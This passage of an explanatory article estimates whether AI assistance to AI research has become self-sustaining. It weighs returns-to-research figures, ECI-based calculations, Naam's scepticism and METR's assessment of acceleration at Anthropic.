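| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers as research input | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing power | About 0.96 |
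| Cunningham and colleagues | AI software, ratio of growth rates | About 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, judgement from several records | 1 to 4 |

(Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% credible intervals, so their model puts a 90% probability on r being inside them.)

For language models, the estimates based on paper counts are above 1 even at the bottom of the range, which at face value favours an explosion. But the same two researchers get about half that value when they measure research input differently.

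### From raw data to r

The OpenAI estimate is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It covers the period from 2022 to 2025 and needs four numbers:

- The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level falls to about a third each year, so software efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year.
- OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, a rate of 1.3.
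- Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, a rate of 0.85.
- Computing power takes about two thirds of research spending, and researchers take the other third.

The last number supplies the weights. In the standard economic model, a company that spends its money well divides it so that 1% more of an input raises research effort by that input's share of spending. Research effort therefore grew at a rate of

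0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

If software and research effort both grew steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is below the threshold, but the margin is far too small to rely on. If software efficiency had grown 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold, r would be just above 1. The spending share matters less. Ho and Whitfill guess that 59% to 75% of spending goes to computing power, and r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 over that range.

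### Which way the errors push

Growing hardware makes r look too high if the calculation counts only researchers. OpenAI's staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29, compared with 0.96 for both inputs. With computing power held fixed, only the researchers' third of the 0.96 remains, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill conclude that their paper-based estimates also have to be divided by three, which leaves 0.42 for computer vision and 0.63 for language models. Only the very top of the language-model range, at 1.07, is then above the threshold. Eth and Davidson's milder correction leaves a range of 0.5 to 2. (Both corrections are too large if better software also makes experiments cheaper.)

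Researchers usually estimate software efficiency as the gain in AI capabilities that extra training compute doesn't explain, so their estimates include gains, like the transformer's, that depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing. Real algorithms depend less on scale than that. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose retraining of older designs produced Tadepalli's lowest estimate, found that software efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

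Crude counts of research labour often bias estimates of r in the other direction, making them too low. A count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry signals past some of a network's layers), which came largely from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research it draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in research input and raise r. Using a sector-wide headcount would raise Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to about 4.4.

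Some errors in measuring labour bias r in the other direction. Counting outside ideas may overstate their contribution, since many might not work at the scale of the largest training runs. Headcounts also leave out growing help from AI tools, which makes r look too high.

These errors are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and 1. The hardware correction is the harder one to avoid, because the question is about progress with fixed hardware. The published values tend to be above the threshold until this correction moves them below it.

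### Fifteen per cent per point

For today's loop, Cunningham and colleagues get around the problem of how much research AI does by considering how much research effort rises when AI models get slightly better. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop is self-sustaining if

returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software growth > 1

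The calculation puts the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The last factor is about 6.5, which means doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency adds the same.

That leaves the middle factor, for which they have almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how large it would have to be. When the returns to research are 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to bring about a doubling of research effort, or progress slows. The doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by

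1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

or about 15%, as a continuous rate. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from one to the other made its research about 15% more productive.

One estimate of what a point has been worth so far comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive, so the estimate assumes a starting benefit of roughly zero. The benefit at the end of the period comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too little for the loop to have been self-sustaining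 over this period. Reaching the threshold would have required a reported gain of nearly twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect without self-reports. He used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Writing code is only part of research, but under all the standard economic models he used, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A doubling over the same 16 points would be an increase of about 4% per point.

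The loop may also be stronger than the 9% implies, because that figure is an average over 16 points, while the condition concerns the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to have risen, since better models can do more kinds of research work. If it rose in a straight line from zero, an average of 9% would mean about 17% by the end, which is above the threshold. If the gain were twofold instead of fourfold, the final figure would be about 9%.

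The 15% requirement is uncertain too. The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the main training run and others cover the whole process of building a model. If progress were tenfold a year and research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the requirement would fall to 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. If progress were 2.5-fold, the requirement would rise to 18%.

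Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much of total research spending this computing represents. Including it would lower the returns to research and raise the requirement. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average up to mid-2026, but it can't show how strong the loop was at the end of that period.

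### A larger shortfall

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated from his reading of the best current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times as strong (15.4% divided by 8.7%).

Much of a gap this size can come from assuming that research effort rises as much as engineers' productivity. The 9% figure is based on that assumption, with a fourfold gain in both. Cunningham and colleagues note that the true effect on research effort tends to be smaller, because labour is only one input to research. The next table gives labour a weight of one third, as in the OpenAI estimate, and includes a twofold productivity gain as well as the fourfold one.

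| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Weight of labour in research | Rise in research effort per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1 | 8.7% | 1.8 times |
| Twofold | 1 | 4.3% | 3.6 times |
| Fourfold | One third | 2.9% | 5.3 times |
| Twofold | One third | 1.4% | 10.7 times |

The last two rows are close to the two ends of Naam's range, so the estimates are compatible. This doesn't mean that Naam made the same corrections.

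A different method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper also gives a weak loop. It treats one extra ECI point as equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI researchers, and weights AI researchers by the share of research spending that goes on running them. At 30%, the loop would sustain itself only if that share were just over half or higher. At 15%, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. If the share were a tenth, the loop would again have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. But nobody outside the companies knows the share, and the 15% and 30% figures come from combining two older studies of different tasks and models.

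Naam supports his scepticism with OpenAI's records of its own research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. Their results in July were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of about three hours.

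These records show how far AI systems are from doing research alone, but people can get a lot more done even with a system that needs help every 15 minutes. The flat results over seven months are better evidence for a weak loop, because they suggest that better models added little to unaided research. Those results come from one company, though, and cover only work that AI did without help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

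METR then looked more closely inside another company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

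METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

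METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

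A twelvefold gain over 16 points would have put Cunningham and colleagues' calculation almost exactly at the threshold, but the internal model is presumably more than 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its gain per point is probably smaller. If the gap were 25 points, for example, the average gain would be about 10% per point. The polls also measure how productive people feel in their own jobs, which is at best a loose guide to the company's total research effort.

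METR listed several reasons it could be overstating the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a news article by Chan and Huamani, reports two of them. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

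Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly accepted the findings. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

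### Why twice the speed isn't enough

The loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up after staff, chips and every other outside input stopped growing, so a doubled pace of progress doesn't show that AI research has crossed the threshold. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. A shift of chips to AI researchers, like the one at OpenAI, can also speed up research temporarily.

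Even an acceleration that comes entirely from AI can happen below the threshold. Let G stand for the product of the three factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, so that the threshold is G = 1. Suppose that AI begins to help with research and G rises from zero to some constant value below 1, while all outside inputs keep growing at their old rates. Growth in capabilities then speeds up and settles at

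1 / (1 − G) times the old rate

The same multiplier applies to software below the threshold when the stock of chips grows. Their estimate of 9% per point gives a G of about 0.56, which eventually makes progress 2.3 times as fast. The calibration that puts AI research below the threshold therefore implies a speed-up at least as large as METR found. A speed-up of 1.9 times requires a G of only 0.47, and METR's interval corresponds to values between 0.33 and 0.64.

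These values of G assume that AI caused the whole acceleration and that growth has already settled at its new rate. If growth is still speeding up, G could be higher. A loop with G above 1 would also pass through a doubled pace on its way to much faster progress, so a single measurement of speed can't distinguish it from a loop that has settled at that pace. The pattern over time is more informative. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, although the record of public models alone could be described that way. Continued acceleration over several more models would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop, though growing inputs could still cause some of it.

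Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress, which is easy to confuse with the threshold for self-acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but a loop with G = 0.5 could reach that speed and stay there indefinitely. She also writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The self-acceleration threshold determines whether it compounds without growing inputs.

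A more direct test would measure the missing factor in the condition, which is how much extra capability adds to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. For instance, an AI company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams and leave the others with the old one for several weeks. If the new model scored one ECI point higher and the returns to research were 1, the teams using it would have to make about 15% more research progress overall to meet the condition. Writing code 15% faster would not be enough, because research also includes choosing and running experiments.
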